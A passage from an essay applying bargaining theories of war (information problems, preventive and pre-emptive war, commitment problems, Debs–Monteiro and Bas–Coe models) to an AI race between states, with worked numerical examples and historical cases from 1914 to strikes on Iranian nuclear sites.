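Test results wouldn't settle disagreements about AI's military value. Even if an AI had brilliant ideas for drone swarms, to take Fearon's example, the result would still depend on factories and on how well the armed forces learned to use the drones. A high score on a test of reasoning or programming is evidence only about the ideas. Delaney expects even the models to become harder for outsiders to judge once developers keep their most advanced ones internal for longer.

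Some military operations can't be tested realistically. Fearon's example is an attempt to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, which would require thousands of uncertain steps to succeed together. An AI could simulate the attack, but its owners would have no real cases to check the forecast against. Two well-informed governments could reasonably draw very different estimates from the same simulation.

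### What fighting reveals

Fighting provides the missing evidence about who is stronger. Slantchev describes how both sides learn something from each battle, until there are again deals both would accept, and they settle. Blainey called this the "stinging ice of reality". This learning explains why most wars end while both sides can still fight.

The air-strike example shows how slow this can be. Suppose that A wins 70 percent of battles if its AI system works and 40 percent if it doesn't, and that the battles don't change the costs or the final odds. After one victory for A, B's belief that the system works rises from 0.20 to 0.30, and A's rises from 0.90 to 0.94. The product in Slantchev's rule falls from 0.28 to 0.254, still just above the cost of 0.25. After a second victory it is 0.21, and a deal is possible again. If A loses the first battle instead, the product rises slightly, because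 B was already sceptical and A attributes most of the defeat to bad luck. If A keeps losing, the two can settle only after its third straight defeat.

A war caused by optimism alone should therefore end once the fighting has shown how strong each side is. If it continues long after that, something else is probably keeping it going. But AI may make this evidence go out of date. If a state can replace its models every few weeks, beating last month's version is weak evidence about the next one, so the losing side can stay optimistic.

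The theory fits the start of the First World War but not the years that followed. Debs recounts that when Russia ordered a general mobilisation in July 1914, which was certain to trigger a European war, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn east, while France planned to attack into Lorraine. Nobody had tried such plans with armies of millions against modern artillery and machine guns. Both had failed by the middle of September, but the war went on for four more years.

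The celebrations are also imperfect evidence of optimism, since German leaders wanted Russia to look like the aggressor. Fey and Ramsay suggest that German leaders may have had a motive other than optimism. They quote Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, who expected a conflict with Russia within a year or two and wanted to fight while Germany could still come out of it fairly well. If that was the motive, the war would be the result of a commitment problem.

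### Is ambiguity or speed the greater danger?

In her essay for the 2025 collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. Governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got, so they assume the worst and may miscalculate. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that a faster race could be safer, partly because she hopes that AGI would help governments predict each other.

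Kreps assumes that rivals can follow each other's progress through published evaluations, the scale of computing and similar signs, and she does not recommend a secret race. She also recognises that a state may lose by being open while its rival hides. Her argument depends heavily on openness that states have good reasons to avoid.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that the danger is speed. Companies and governments in a hurry cut corners on safety, and military AI systems reacting to each other could escalate a clash before anyone understood it. He points out that the Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and strategic thinking, while the situation in AI can change within weeks or months. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to attack, even on incomplete information.

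The early Cold War doesn't show whether Kreps or Brundage is right, because nuclear arsenals were changing very fast in the same years that governments were most uncertain about them. They also had different timetables in mind, with Kreps assuming that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away and Brundage predicting that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The cryptographic discoveries of 2026 fit his timetable better than hers.

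They would have to agree on how much haste raises the yearly risk of war. Suppose the ambiguous period carries a 2 percent risk each year. Shortening it from 15 years to 5 would cut the total risk from about 26 percent to about 10 percent if the yearly risk stayed the same. If racing raised the yearly risk to 6 percent, the total over 5 years would be about 27 percent. In this example, Kreps's case therefore requires the yearly risk during the race to stay below roughly 6 percent. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers. Under Slantchev's rule, less disagreement between the two sides would help, but speed doesn't reduce disagreement unless each side can see what the other is doing. A fast race in secret could leave them with estimates that are months old and a larger difference between the best and worst cases.

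Fearon describes an opposing effect. If AI makes it easier to break into military networks, commanders will be less sure that any complicated operation will go as planned. When something fails, they won't know whether an enemy or their own side caused it. He thinks this worry could be "a mild force for peace" if both sides share it to a similar degree. In the air-strike example, if each side lowered its estimate of its own chances by 0.05, the total would fall from 1.28 to 1.18 and a deal would be possible again.

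This works only if each side fears for its own networks more than it counts on having broken into its rival's. Fearon accepts that a state might attack much more effectively, at least for a while, if its AI could find every hidden intrusion in its own systems and also disable the enemy's command networks. That state would have good reason to be confident, while its rival, unaware of the break-in, would have no reason to become less so.

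## When a coming loss of power makes war rational

Better information doesn't always bring peace. During the 1930s Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Hitler, hoping to satisfy him but not knowing his aims. A few days before the war began, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the east, he didn't "see any way of accommodating him". In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell points out that Britain fought after it had become *more* certain about its opponent. Models in which uncertainty is the only obstacle to peace can't explain this, because in them a fully informed state would always rather concede what its rival requires than fight. Uncertainty may still have contributed to the war, since Germany may have misjudged Britain's resolve.

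An expected change in power can lead two fully informed states to fight. A declining state starts a **preventive war** to avoid bargaining or fighting later from a weaker position. To prevent the war, the rising state would have to promise not to use its future strength, but it would later gain by breaking that promise.

### The most a rising state can offer

Let A be the declining state and B the rising one. Today they divide a prize worth 1, and all future prizes together have a present value of W to each of them. A wins a war with probability p if it fights now and with a lower probability, p′, if it fights tomorrow. The winner takes everything from then on. As before, war costs A an amount a and B an amount b.

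If A attacks today, it can expect

p(1 + W) − a.

If A waits, B can hand over the whole of today's prize, worth 1, but no more than that. Tomorrow B could get (1 − p′)W − b by fighting, so it will accept nothing less, whatever it promised the day before. That leaves A with at most p′W + b. A therefore attacks if

p(1 + W) − a > 1 + p′W + b,

which simplifies to

W(p − p′) > 1 − p + a + b.

The left side is what A loses by letting its odds of winning fall. On the right, 1 − p is the share of today's prize that B could give A beyond what A could expect to win by fighting, and a + b is the combined cost of war that the two sides avoid. The condition favours peace because it assumes that A receives everything peace saves tomorrow. If A would still rather fight, no offer from B could prevent war.

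Suppose p = 0.6, W = 4 and war costs each side 0.1. The right side is then 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and attacking today is worth 2.9 to A.

| A's chance tomorrow | W(p − p′) | 1 − p + a + b | Most A can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.1 | Room for a deal |
| 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.9 | A is indifferent |
| 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.9 | War |

Even in the last row, there is a settlement that both sides prefer to war. If A received 0.6 of the prize today and in every later round, the deal would be worth 3.0 to A and 2.0 to B, compared with 2.9 and 1.9 from fighting. But once A's chance of winning had dropped to 0.2, B could expect 3.1 from a war and only 1.6 from the old deal. A knows today that B would then demand new terms.

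B falls short by 1.0, the difference between 2.9 and 1.9. It could prevent the war if it could borrow that much against its future gains and pay A now. Powell notes in a later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, that access to capital markets or foreign aid could ease the problem in this way. A bad economy makes the problem worse. If today's prize were worth only 0.5, the right side of the condition would drop to 0.4, and even a fall in A's odds from 0.6 to 0.5 would put A at the threshold for attacking.

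Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the *peace* it will have to accept later, so the argument applies even if A doesn't fear invasion. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it still would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained a great deal of leverage over the United States, which relied on oil.

A also doesn't need to think that B is unusually greedy or dishonest. In 1914 Russia might have liked to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans as its army grew. Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing, because Austria would have given way to a stronger Russia, and Russia would have been tempted to take advantage. A declining state also has a credibility problem. If Austria could have committed itself to fight later rather than accept larger Russian demands, the growth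 of the Russian army would have weakened Austria's bargaining position less.

### Who gains from tomorrow's peace?

Fearon's 1995 condition gives everything that peace saves to the rising state, which makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand in each round. He writes p₁ and p₂ for the *rising* state's chances today and tomorrow, c for the declining state's cost of war, and δ for how much a benefit one round later is worth relative to the same benefit now. The declining state attacks when

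δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

With A as the declining state, this is the same as

W(p − p′) > 1 − p + a(1 − δ).

Only the cost term has changed. In the example, W = 4 corresponds to δ = 0.8, so the right side is 0.42 instead of 0.6. A now reaches the threshold for war when its odds fall by 0.105, rather than 0.15. For falls between these two values, peace depends on how the two sides would share tomorrow's savings.

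The cost of war restrains A surprisingly little in Fearon's version. If A fights today, it pays a. If it waits, B will push its share down until A is barely willing to accept it, and A loses the same amount one round later. Threatening a declining state with a more destructive war may therefore do little good unless it also expects decent treatment afterwards. (This stops being true when a is so large that fighting tomorrow would be worth less than nothing to A. B can't take more than everything, so any further increase in the cost counts fully against attacking today.)

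Powell's 2006 result is more general. At least one side prefers to fight if the rising state's expected value from fighting grows from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the amount a war would destroy. In the example, when A's chance of winning falls to 0.2, B's value from war rises from 1.9 to 3.1, a gain of 1.2 that exceeds the surplus of 0.2. When A's chance falls only to 0.5, B's value from war stays at 1.9, because B's better odds only make up for the round that has passed. The condition in the previous section is Powell's condition applied to this game. Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups, long civil wars and the ways political parties limit what their successors can do.

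For very patient states, today's prize is a negligible part of the total. If a war would destroy a fraction d of everything, Powell's condition then becomes

(p − p′)(1 − d) > d.

A shift in power of about 0.11 can lead to a war that destroys a tenth of the prize, while a war that destroys a fifth requires a shift of more than 0.25. If war would destroy half the prize or more, no shift is large enough to cause it. These figures again assume that the declining state gets whatever is saved by avoiding war tomorrow.

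Shifts this large may be uncommon. Powell concedes in his survey that the requirement looks suspect, since a state that is falling behind can usually make up some of the loss by spending more on its army. The best statistical evidence he cites comes from American state politics. Democrats who expected to lose control soon, for example, were more likely to pass laws that made their policies harder to reverse. But under legislative rules, a few seats can decide control of a whole legislature, and it is less clear what would shift military power so abruptly. An ally changing sides might do so. Powell regards the importance of shifting power as an open question.

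Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. *Putin's Preventive War* makes a similar case about Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and lists China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 as earlier examples. Such cases show that fear of decline is a common motive, but not that the inequality held, because leaders with the same fear often don't attack. In 1914, German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. Fearon concludes that fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to *risk* war, but probably led to war only in combination with other causes, such as hidden information.

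### The same fall in smaller steps

Suppose A's chance of winning still falls from 0.6 to 0.2, with the same costs and W, but over several rounds. If it falls in two steps of 0.2, the first step gives 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is more than 0.6, so A attacks. If it falls in four steps of 0.1, the first step gives 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, which is less than 0.6, so B can keep the peace by handing over most of the prize while A is still strong.

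| Round | A's chance of winning | A's value from war | A's share of that round's prize | A's value from the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 onwards | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

In every round, the deal gives each side 0.1 more than war would, so neither has a reason to break it. B does badly at first, getting nothing in the first round, but it avoids war while it grows stronger.

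However, Krainin (2015) found that even relatively slow shifts can cause preventive war if they persist. In the preventive-war models above, power shifts once and then stays where it is, and Powell's general condition applies to one period's change at a time. Krainin instead lets the decline continue, so the losses can add up.

An example with two more patient states shows how. Each round's prize counts for 0.9 of the one before, so W equals 9, and war costs each side 0.3. A's odds fall by 0.1 a round, as in the table. The first step passes the test for peace because 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 is less than 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. The later steps pass more easily.

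But A can look two rounds ahead. Attacking now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 = 5.7. If A waits two rounds, B can give it at most the whole prize both times, worth 1.9. By then A's chance of winning is 0.4, so B would leave it at most 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 = 4.3, worth about 3.5 today. Waiting therefore brings A at most 5.4, so it attacks at once. A grows weaker every round, but peace saves the cost of only one war, however many rounds it lasts.

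Krainin also found that a shift in power may cause war only after some delay. A state that expects its decline to start in ten years has little reason to fight now if its odds of winning will be just as good in nine. These results bring the bargaining theory closer to power transition theory, an older school that studies how rising states overtake leading ones over decades.

### Takeoff speed as a fall in the odds

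The speed of an AI takeoff would affect the size of p − p′ in each round. A round is the time two governments need to negotiate a new deal and put it into effect. Suppose that this takes six months, and that a takeoff would reduce the chance of winning for A, the slower state, from 0.6 to 0.2. If the takeoff lasted two years, A's chance would fall by 0.1 a round, as in the table, and B could buy A off. If the takeoff lasted one year, A's chance would fall by 0.2 a round, and if it lasted six months or less, by 0.4 in a single round. With W = 4 and costs of 0.1, A would attack in both faster cases.

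Meeting more often helps less than one might expect. If the governments met every three months, A's odds would fall half as far between meetings, but the prize B could hand over between meetings would also be half as large. It is more useful to compare how much B can hand over during the whole takeoff with how much A stands to lose by the end of it.

The length of the takeoff can decide whether A attacks. Suppose the entire prize, now and in the future, is worth 1 today, both governments discount the future by 5 percent a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of the prize. With a 60 percent chance of winning now, A can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from attacking today. If the takeoff lasts three years, the prize during that time is worth about 0.14, and B can give A all of it. Afterwards, B would have an 80 percent chance of winning and could expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the remainder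 from fighting, so A can keep at most 0.36 of it, worth about 0.31 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most about 0.45 to A, which is less than 0.48, so A attacks. If the takeoff lasts five years, waiting is worth up to about 0.50, and the two can make a deal.

The dividing line is about four years, but it rises to nearly nine if war would destroy only a tenth of the prize. If war would destroy three tenths, B could buy A off even if the entire shift happened overnight. The discount rate also matters, because more patient governments care more about the years after the takeoff. Whether a takeoff is fast enough to cause a war therefore depends on how far it moves the odds, how destructive the war would be and how much the two governments care about the distant future.

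Delaney thinks that before one state develops superintelligence, commitment problems raise the risk of war more than hidden information does. He calls the danger "pre-emptive war", but a state that attacks because it expects to be weaker later is fighting a preventive war.

### The advantage of striking first

In a **pre-emptive war**, a state attacks because it thinks an attack on it is imminent and that striking first brings an advantage. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone. Repeated dealings don't help, because a man killed by a shot in the back can't retaliate later.

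Suppose A wins with probability f if it strikes first and s if B does. A will keep the peace only if its share is at least f − a. B will keep it only if A's share is no more than s + b. The range of settlements that neither side would break by attacking therefore disappears when

f − s > a + b,

that is, when the gain from striking first exceeds the combined cost of the war. With costs of 0.10 and 0.15, suppose A would win with probability 0.7 by striking first and 0.5 after being struck. A's share can then be anything from 0.60 to 0.65. If the two chances were 0.75 and 0.45, A would want at least 0.65 and B would let it have no more than 0.60.

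Both sides would still prefer a settlement to war in the second case, because they can't both strike first. Powell treats this as another sudden shift in power. When A decides to negotiate, it gives B the chance to attack first, which lowers A's odds of winning from f to s even though neither side's forces have changed.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. Leaders would have to believe that one side will always want to attack, however they settle their disputes. Leaders didn't reason this way even in July 1914, when many of them had extreme views about the value of attacking first, and they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages are more likely to leave less room for a deal and so make other problems harder to solve.

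An "offensive advantage" can also mean that attacking is cheaper than defending, which narrows the room for a deal but doesn't create a commitment problem. Or it can mean that new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, in which case states that care most about survival may become less willing to fight.

### How does fighting solve the problem?

About a quarter of civil wars last a decade or more, and Powell suspects that commitment problems explain these long wars better than hidden information does. But if neither side can trust the other's promises, it is not obvious why such a war would stop before one side was destroyed.

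Leventoğlu and Slantchev's main objection to the theory, in *The Armed Peace* (2007), is that it doesn't explain how a commitment problem could cause a war if the two sides can make peace while the problem remains, or why they would fight if fighting doesn't remove it. Of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended without a total military victory. The preventive-war condition avoids this objection by assuming that the winner takes everything for good.

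Leventoğlu and Slantchev answer with a model in which war is a series of battles. In each round the two sides bargain, then each decides whether to fight. A side that attacks while the other holds back gets a large advantage in that battle. To keep the peace, each must threaten to answer a surprise attack with a war long enough to make the attack unprofitable. While there are still a lot of resources to capture, even that threat may be too weak. It is also hard to believe, because each side knows the other would rather settle early. Each battle destroys some of the resources, so a surprise attack becomes less rewarding, and eventually the threat is strong enough to sustain a settlement.

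This solution is bleak because the two sides can make peace only at certain points in the war, and by then both may be worse off than if they had given up the whole prize at the start. But it explains how rational states could fight for a while and then settle without either having learned anything new.

Their model is about surprise attacks, though they think the result applies more widely because all these commitment problems depend on a large shift in power. The result fits preventive war less well when the rising state's strength comes from something the fighting doesn't affect, such as a growing economy. If the two sides made peace after a year and B was still rising, A would face the same choice again with worse odds. A limited preventive war makes sense only if it stops or slows the rival's growth, so the declining state has reason to target whatever produces that growth. The rising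 state may prefer to slow its growth or trade away some of its advantage rather than be attacked.

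## Bargaining over the AI programme itself

The preventive-war condition takes the shift in power as given, but a state chooses whether to build an AI programme and how large to make it. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why the rising state would not give up some of its future strength now to remove its rival's reason to attack.

In Chadefaux's model, two states bargain for two rounds. Each offer divides both a territory and the resources that determine who would win a war in the next round. He proves that they never fight, however large or sudden the shift in power would otherwise have been. The rising state doesn't have to promise restraint, because after the deal it is too weak to demand more.

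In the earlier example, the declining state A's chance of winning a war was about to fall from 0.6 to 0.2. A attacked because war was worth 2.9 to it and waiting at most 1.9. Suppose the rising state, B, cuts back its programme so that A's chance falls only to 0.45. If B also hands over all of today's prize, A can get 2.9 by waiting. B keeps 2.1, compared with 1.9 from war. B would do even better by growing to full strength in peace, but A would attack first. In his dissertation, *Negotiating Power*, Chadefaux (2009) adds that the result holds under uncertainty about growth rates and for any bargaining procedure in which war is an option.

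States have made deals of this kind. After the First World War the United States was on course to overtake the British navy, but under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 it destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul rebuilt the French navy to only two thirds the size of Britain's, to avoid provoking an attack. Chadefaux suspects that many more cases leave no record, because governments decide against building what would alarm their neighbours. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because the absence of a treaty can then also count as evidence for it.

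### When such deals fail

A state can scrap its ships, but it can't give up what its engineers know. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems to, because knowledge and morale mostly work by making material forces more effective. This is partly true of AI, since a government that knows a training method can't do much with it if it has few chips. But a limit on chips would have to tighten as better algorithms got more out of each chip.

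Some capabilities come in a single step. A state without nuclear weapons can't offer to acquire only a tenth of its first bomb, so it may have to concede either too much or too little. AI would pose the same problem if most of its military value arrived at one threshold, such as the development of systems that could do AI research without people.

A more serious obstacle to bargaining over AI is that AI may produce both power and income. Battleships have few civilian uses, but Chadefaux doubts that China would give up economic growth just to reassure its neighbours, and AI is much more like growth than battleships. He finds that when power and income overlap, war can occur if the rising state is less patient than the declining one, because the rising state won't make large sacrifices now for later gains. He suggests that a declining autocracy and a rising democracy would be the worst pair,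 assuming autocrats are more patient, but he also says that nobody can observe patience directly.

Having other rivals also makes limits harder to accept. If the United States slowed its AI programme to reassure China, it would also become weaker relative to everyone else. Leaders may face opposition at home too. In 1930 a would-be assassin attacked the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, who had signed a follow-up to the Washington treaty. Many officers and right-wing politicians considered the new treaty treason. Even a leader who survives such opposition can't guarantee that the next one will keep the limits.

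A rising state can also hold back by limiting what there is to fight over. In Liu and Wen (2021), *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, the rising state keeps trade barriers that cost both sides money, because a declining state has less reason to start a trade war over a smaller market. They argue that China gave up this protection when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and that the American tariffs of 2018 followed. A single case can't rule out other explanations for those tariffs.

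### Chips and the factories that make them

Advanced chips are worth money and also add to military power, so a state that gives some up today may face larger demands tomorrow. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, shows that states will still concede such things, as long as they can do it in small enough steps.

In Fearon's model, two states repeatedly divide territory, and each division determines their odds of winning if they fight in the next round. One state makes the demands and the other accepts or fights. Fearon proves that they don't fight if the territory is finely divisible, neither state is risk-seeking, and small transfers change the odds only slightly. The state making demands takes territory in steps too small for the other to go to war over.

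Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, war costs 0.1, and each round counts for 0.8 of the one before. If the territory had no effect on power, the demanding state could take an extra 2 percent at once, but no more. If the territory does affect power, the state can take only 0.4 percent a round, so it needs five rounds to gain 2 percent, but it can then keep taking more until its rival has nothing left.

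Whether the demands stop depends on how strongly resources affect the odds of winning a war. If a small lead in resources brings only a small military advantage, the two states end up near an even split. If it brings a large advantage, the smaller state loses nearly everything without a war. AI would be closer to the second case if a lead in chips let a state improve its AI faster and so widen its lead.

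War becomes possible when a small transfer causes a jump in power. Fearon's examples are a river bank and the Golan Heights, and a chip factory could be another. Suppose A holds 0.6 of the prize and B holds 0.4, but each has an even chance of winning a war. If the current prize is worth 1, future prizes are worth 4, and war costs each side 0.1, then war is worth 2.4 to each. Keeping its current share is worth only 2.0 to B, so B will fight unless it gets more.

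If A hands over a tenth of the prize in money, each side has half, worth 2.5, and both are better off than in a war. If that tenth is instead a factory that would raise B's odds to 0.7, A can expect at most 1.3 from later rounds. Even if B let A have the entire prize in the current round, A would get only 2.3 in total, so it refuses and the two fight. They could avoid war if B could promise not to use its new strength, or if A could hand over something else. Powell sees the same mechanism here as in preventive war.

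By this reasoning, selling chips is safer than selling the means to make them, because chips go out of date and the seller can stop supplying new batches, while a factory keeps producing for years. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of both advanced chips and the machines that make them, and the restriction on machines fits Fearon's argument better.

Leaders may also perceive a jump that isn't there. Fearon credits the political scientist Harrison Wagner with suggesting that people don't think in smooth probabilities, and may feel that they have a chance now but would be crushed if they conceded anything more. A government that believed one more data centre would give its rival AGI might refuse a concession that in fact mattered little.

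### Hidden programmes and attacks on suspicion

All these deals require each side to know what the other is building. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, treat the rise in power as an investment that a state can make openly or in secret. If the rival always sees the investment, the state doesn't invest, because the rival would attack if it did, and so there is peace.

A state that can hide its investment in an AI programme may hope to present its new strength as an accomplished fact. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

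The running example shows how little suspicion this takes. Suppose A makes the offers and leaves B just willing to accept. If B has no programme, peace is worth 3.1 to A. If B has a secret one, A finds out too late and ends up with 1.5. Attacking is worth 2.9 in either case. A therefore attacks when it thinks the probability of a secret programme is more than

(a + b) / W(p − p′) = 0.2 / 1.6,

or one in eight.

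B gains 1.6 from a programme that A fails to detect. Suppose the programme costs B 0.4. Debs and Monteiro call A's information good enough when B's gain, multiplied by the chance that A fails to detect the programme, is no more than the programme's cost. With these numbers, that chance can be at most 0.4/1.6, or one in four, so A would have to detect a programme at least three times in four.

If A detects only half of all programmes, neither side can always make the same choice. If A never attacked without evidence, B would always build. If B always built, A would always attack, and B would then do better not to build. In equilibrium, B builds about 22 percent of the time, and A attacks half the time when it detects no programme. Seventy percent of A's attacks hit a state that has no programme.

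If war cost half as much, A would attack if it thought there was a one-in-sixteen chance that its rival was arming. Debs and Monteiro conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that aren't arming.

### How close is the rival to finishing?

Governments often know that a programme exists but not how advanced it is. In Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, a nuclear programme has two stages, and a rival state occasionally learns which one the programme has reached. In the case they analyse most closely, the rival attacks immediately if it learns that the programme is in the second stage. If it learns that the programme is still in the first, it becomes less worried and its wait starts over. If it learns nothing for long enough, it attacks based on its estimate alone, and may find that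 the programme was still in the first stage.

The table applies their formula to a programme with a 20 percent chance of finishing the first stage in each round. It gives the rival's estimate of the probability that the programme has reached the second stage.

| Rounds without news | If the second stage has a 10% chance of success per round | If it has a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 13% |
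| 2 | 32% | 21% |
| 4 | 52% | 29% |
| 6 | 65% | 33% |
| Very many | Approaches 100% | Approaches 37.5% |

The estimates in the last column stay low because a programme that had reached a quick final stage would probably have produced a bomb by now. But waiting is still more dangerous in the second case, because after four rounds of silence the programme has about a 17 percent chance of succeeding in the next round, compared with about 6 percent in the first. Bas and Coe find that a much quicker final stage usually makes the rival attack so much sooner that the programme becomes less likely to succeed. A fast AI takeoff would resemble the quick final stage.

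In Bas and Coe's model, better monitoring makes the rival willing to wait longer and reduces the number of mistaken attacks, but it often increases the total number of wars because the rival catches more programmes in the second stage. This seems to contradict Debs and Monteiro's argument that good information keeps the peace. The results differ because Bas and Coe assume that a state invests whenever it can unless there is a deal to stop. Monitoring can deter a state from starting a programme, but it can also expose one already under way. The United States and China both have large AI programmes already, so the second effect is a real worry unless monitoring comes with an agreement.

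### Strikes on nuclear programmes

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps carried out the first large statistical study of attacks on nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. They examined pairs of states from 1941 to 2000 and recorded both attacks and cases in which leaders seriously considered one. A state was more likely to attack, or seriously consider it, when the two countries had fought before, when the target was highly autocratic and when their foreign policy interests differed greatly.

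Few strikes have actually been carried out. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, covers a little over ten, many of them on "peaceful" programmes under international inspection. Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye* extends the record to 2023 and finds a rising trend. Some strikes, such as the Allied raids on heavy water production in occupied Norway, took place during wars that had started for other reasons, so they are poor evidence about what starts a war.

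Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, and no wider war followed. But Iraq then began a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium, and outsiders learned its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. The strike thus encouraged a hidden programme in place of a visible one, and hidden programmes are more dangerous in Debs and Monteiro's model.

Debs and Monteiro use the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as their main illustration. Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme more than a decade earlier, but the American government didn't believe its denials. The case fits the model well, including in the absence of a weapons programme, but it is an imperfect test because the Bush administration had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam Hussein.

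The United States had chosen not to attack two much stronger countries. In June 1946 President Truman wrote himself a note about dropping an atomic bomb on Stalin, but he did nothing to stop the Soviet programme. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) attribute this partly to the American expectation that the Soviets would need a long time to copy the bomb, which in fact took them three more years. In their model, governments act on the shift in power they expect, so they can ignore a large shift that is coming or fight over one that never happens.

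The Americans had a better idea of when China would get the bomb. The Kennedy administration discussed a strike and sounded out the Soviet Union about it. In September 1964, a month before China's first test, President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. State Department analysts had argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power very much and that a strike would only delay it. Bas and Coe's theory predicts restraint when the expected shift in power is small or short-lived, even if it is imminent.

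The choice of targets also fits Schub's (2017) finding in *Unfair fights* that preventive conflict is more likely when one side starts out much stronger, and that a rising state catching up with its rival is not especially dangerous. If that holds for AI, it is mildly reassuring about the United States and China.

Iran is the most recent case. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. American intelligence chiefs had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon. But international inspectors estimated that it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is most of the way to weapons grade. The attackers seem to have cared more about how quickly Iran could build a bomb than about whether it had decided to.

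Estimates of the delay ranged from a few months, in an early American intelligence assessment, to about two years, in the Pentagon's. The first campaign made the programme harder to monitor, because Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer account for the uranium. It also did not settle the dispute, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, with aims that went well beyond the nuclear sites.

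### How an AI programme differs as a target

Israel needed to destroy only one reactor in 1981, but a leading AI power has many large data centres, and a developer that loses one can move some of its work to others. Chip factories offer fewer targets, since only a few make the most advanced chips. But most of those are in Taiwan, and destroying them would hurt the American programme and much of the world economy as well as any rival.

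Private companies own most of the data centres, which also serve ordinary customers, including some in the attacker's own country, so an attacker would have more to lose from a strike. Private ownership also makes military investment harder to identify. A satellite can show that a company is building a data centre, but the same chips can run a shopping assistant or plan an air campaign. Debs and Monteiro's peaceful outcome requires the rival to recognise a military investment. With AI, a threat to attack any large investment would threaten a whole industry.

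The owner of a trained model can copy it to another site in hours, whereas enriching more uranium takes years. An attack after training would therefore have to destroy the computers needed to run the model, not just the site where it was trained. This gives a rival reason to attack earlier, when the evidence about the programme is weakest.

The leader could also be tempted to attack if rivals can copy its technology, because its monopoly might not last long. Bas and Coe describe how, in the Musket Wars of early nineteenth-century New Zealand, Maori tribes that had just acquired guns attacked tribes that had none, before those tribes could get guns too. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) think a preventive war over AGI is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to start one to keep its own monopoly than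 to prevent a rival's.

Rivals may get much less warning than with nuclear weapons. Bas and Coe assume that everyone finds out at once when a state gets the bomb. An AI developer doesn't have to test its system in the open, and it can keep its strongest models to itself. A rival that has heard nothing therefore can't conclude that the programme is probably still unfinished, as it could in the last column of the table, and its suspicion would keep growing.

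Finally, a strike on an AI programme might not delay it for long. In the models above, winning a war ends the threat for good. If an attack only postpones the shift by one round, A saves 0.32 in the running example instead of 1.6. That could still justify small-scale sabotage, but it would justify a war much less often. A short delay would be worth more if the attacker could use it to catch up or to negotiate limits it could verify, and very little if the target rebuilt within a year, in secret and with more reason to hurry.

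## Whether AI would shift power enough to provoke a preventive attack

The leading AI powers may already be close to a stand-off in which each would sabotage the other's bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this **mutual assured AI malfunction**, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which a state that launches a nuclear attack can expect to be destroyed in return. Sabotage could range from a covert cyberattack that spoils a model's training to missile strikes on data centres. They hope the threat alone would stop a state from racing ahead. If it didn't, a rival would have to choose between a preventive attack and living under the leader's power.

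The rival would have good reason to attack only if five premises held:

1. AI progress will be fast.
2. The leading state will keep its lead.
3. The lead will give it military dominance.
4. Its rivals will see this coming.
5. An attack would stop or delay the leader at a cost the attacker could bear.

If each of the five premises had an 80 percent chance of holding, and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be only about one in three. But they aren't independent. A very fast takeoff, for example, would make a lasting lead more likely but leave rivals less time to notice.

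### How fast would military power change?

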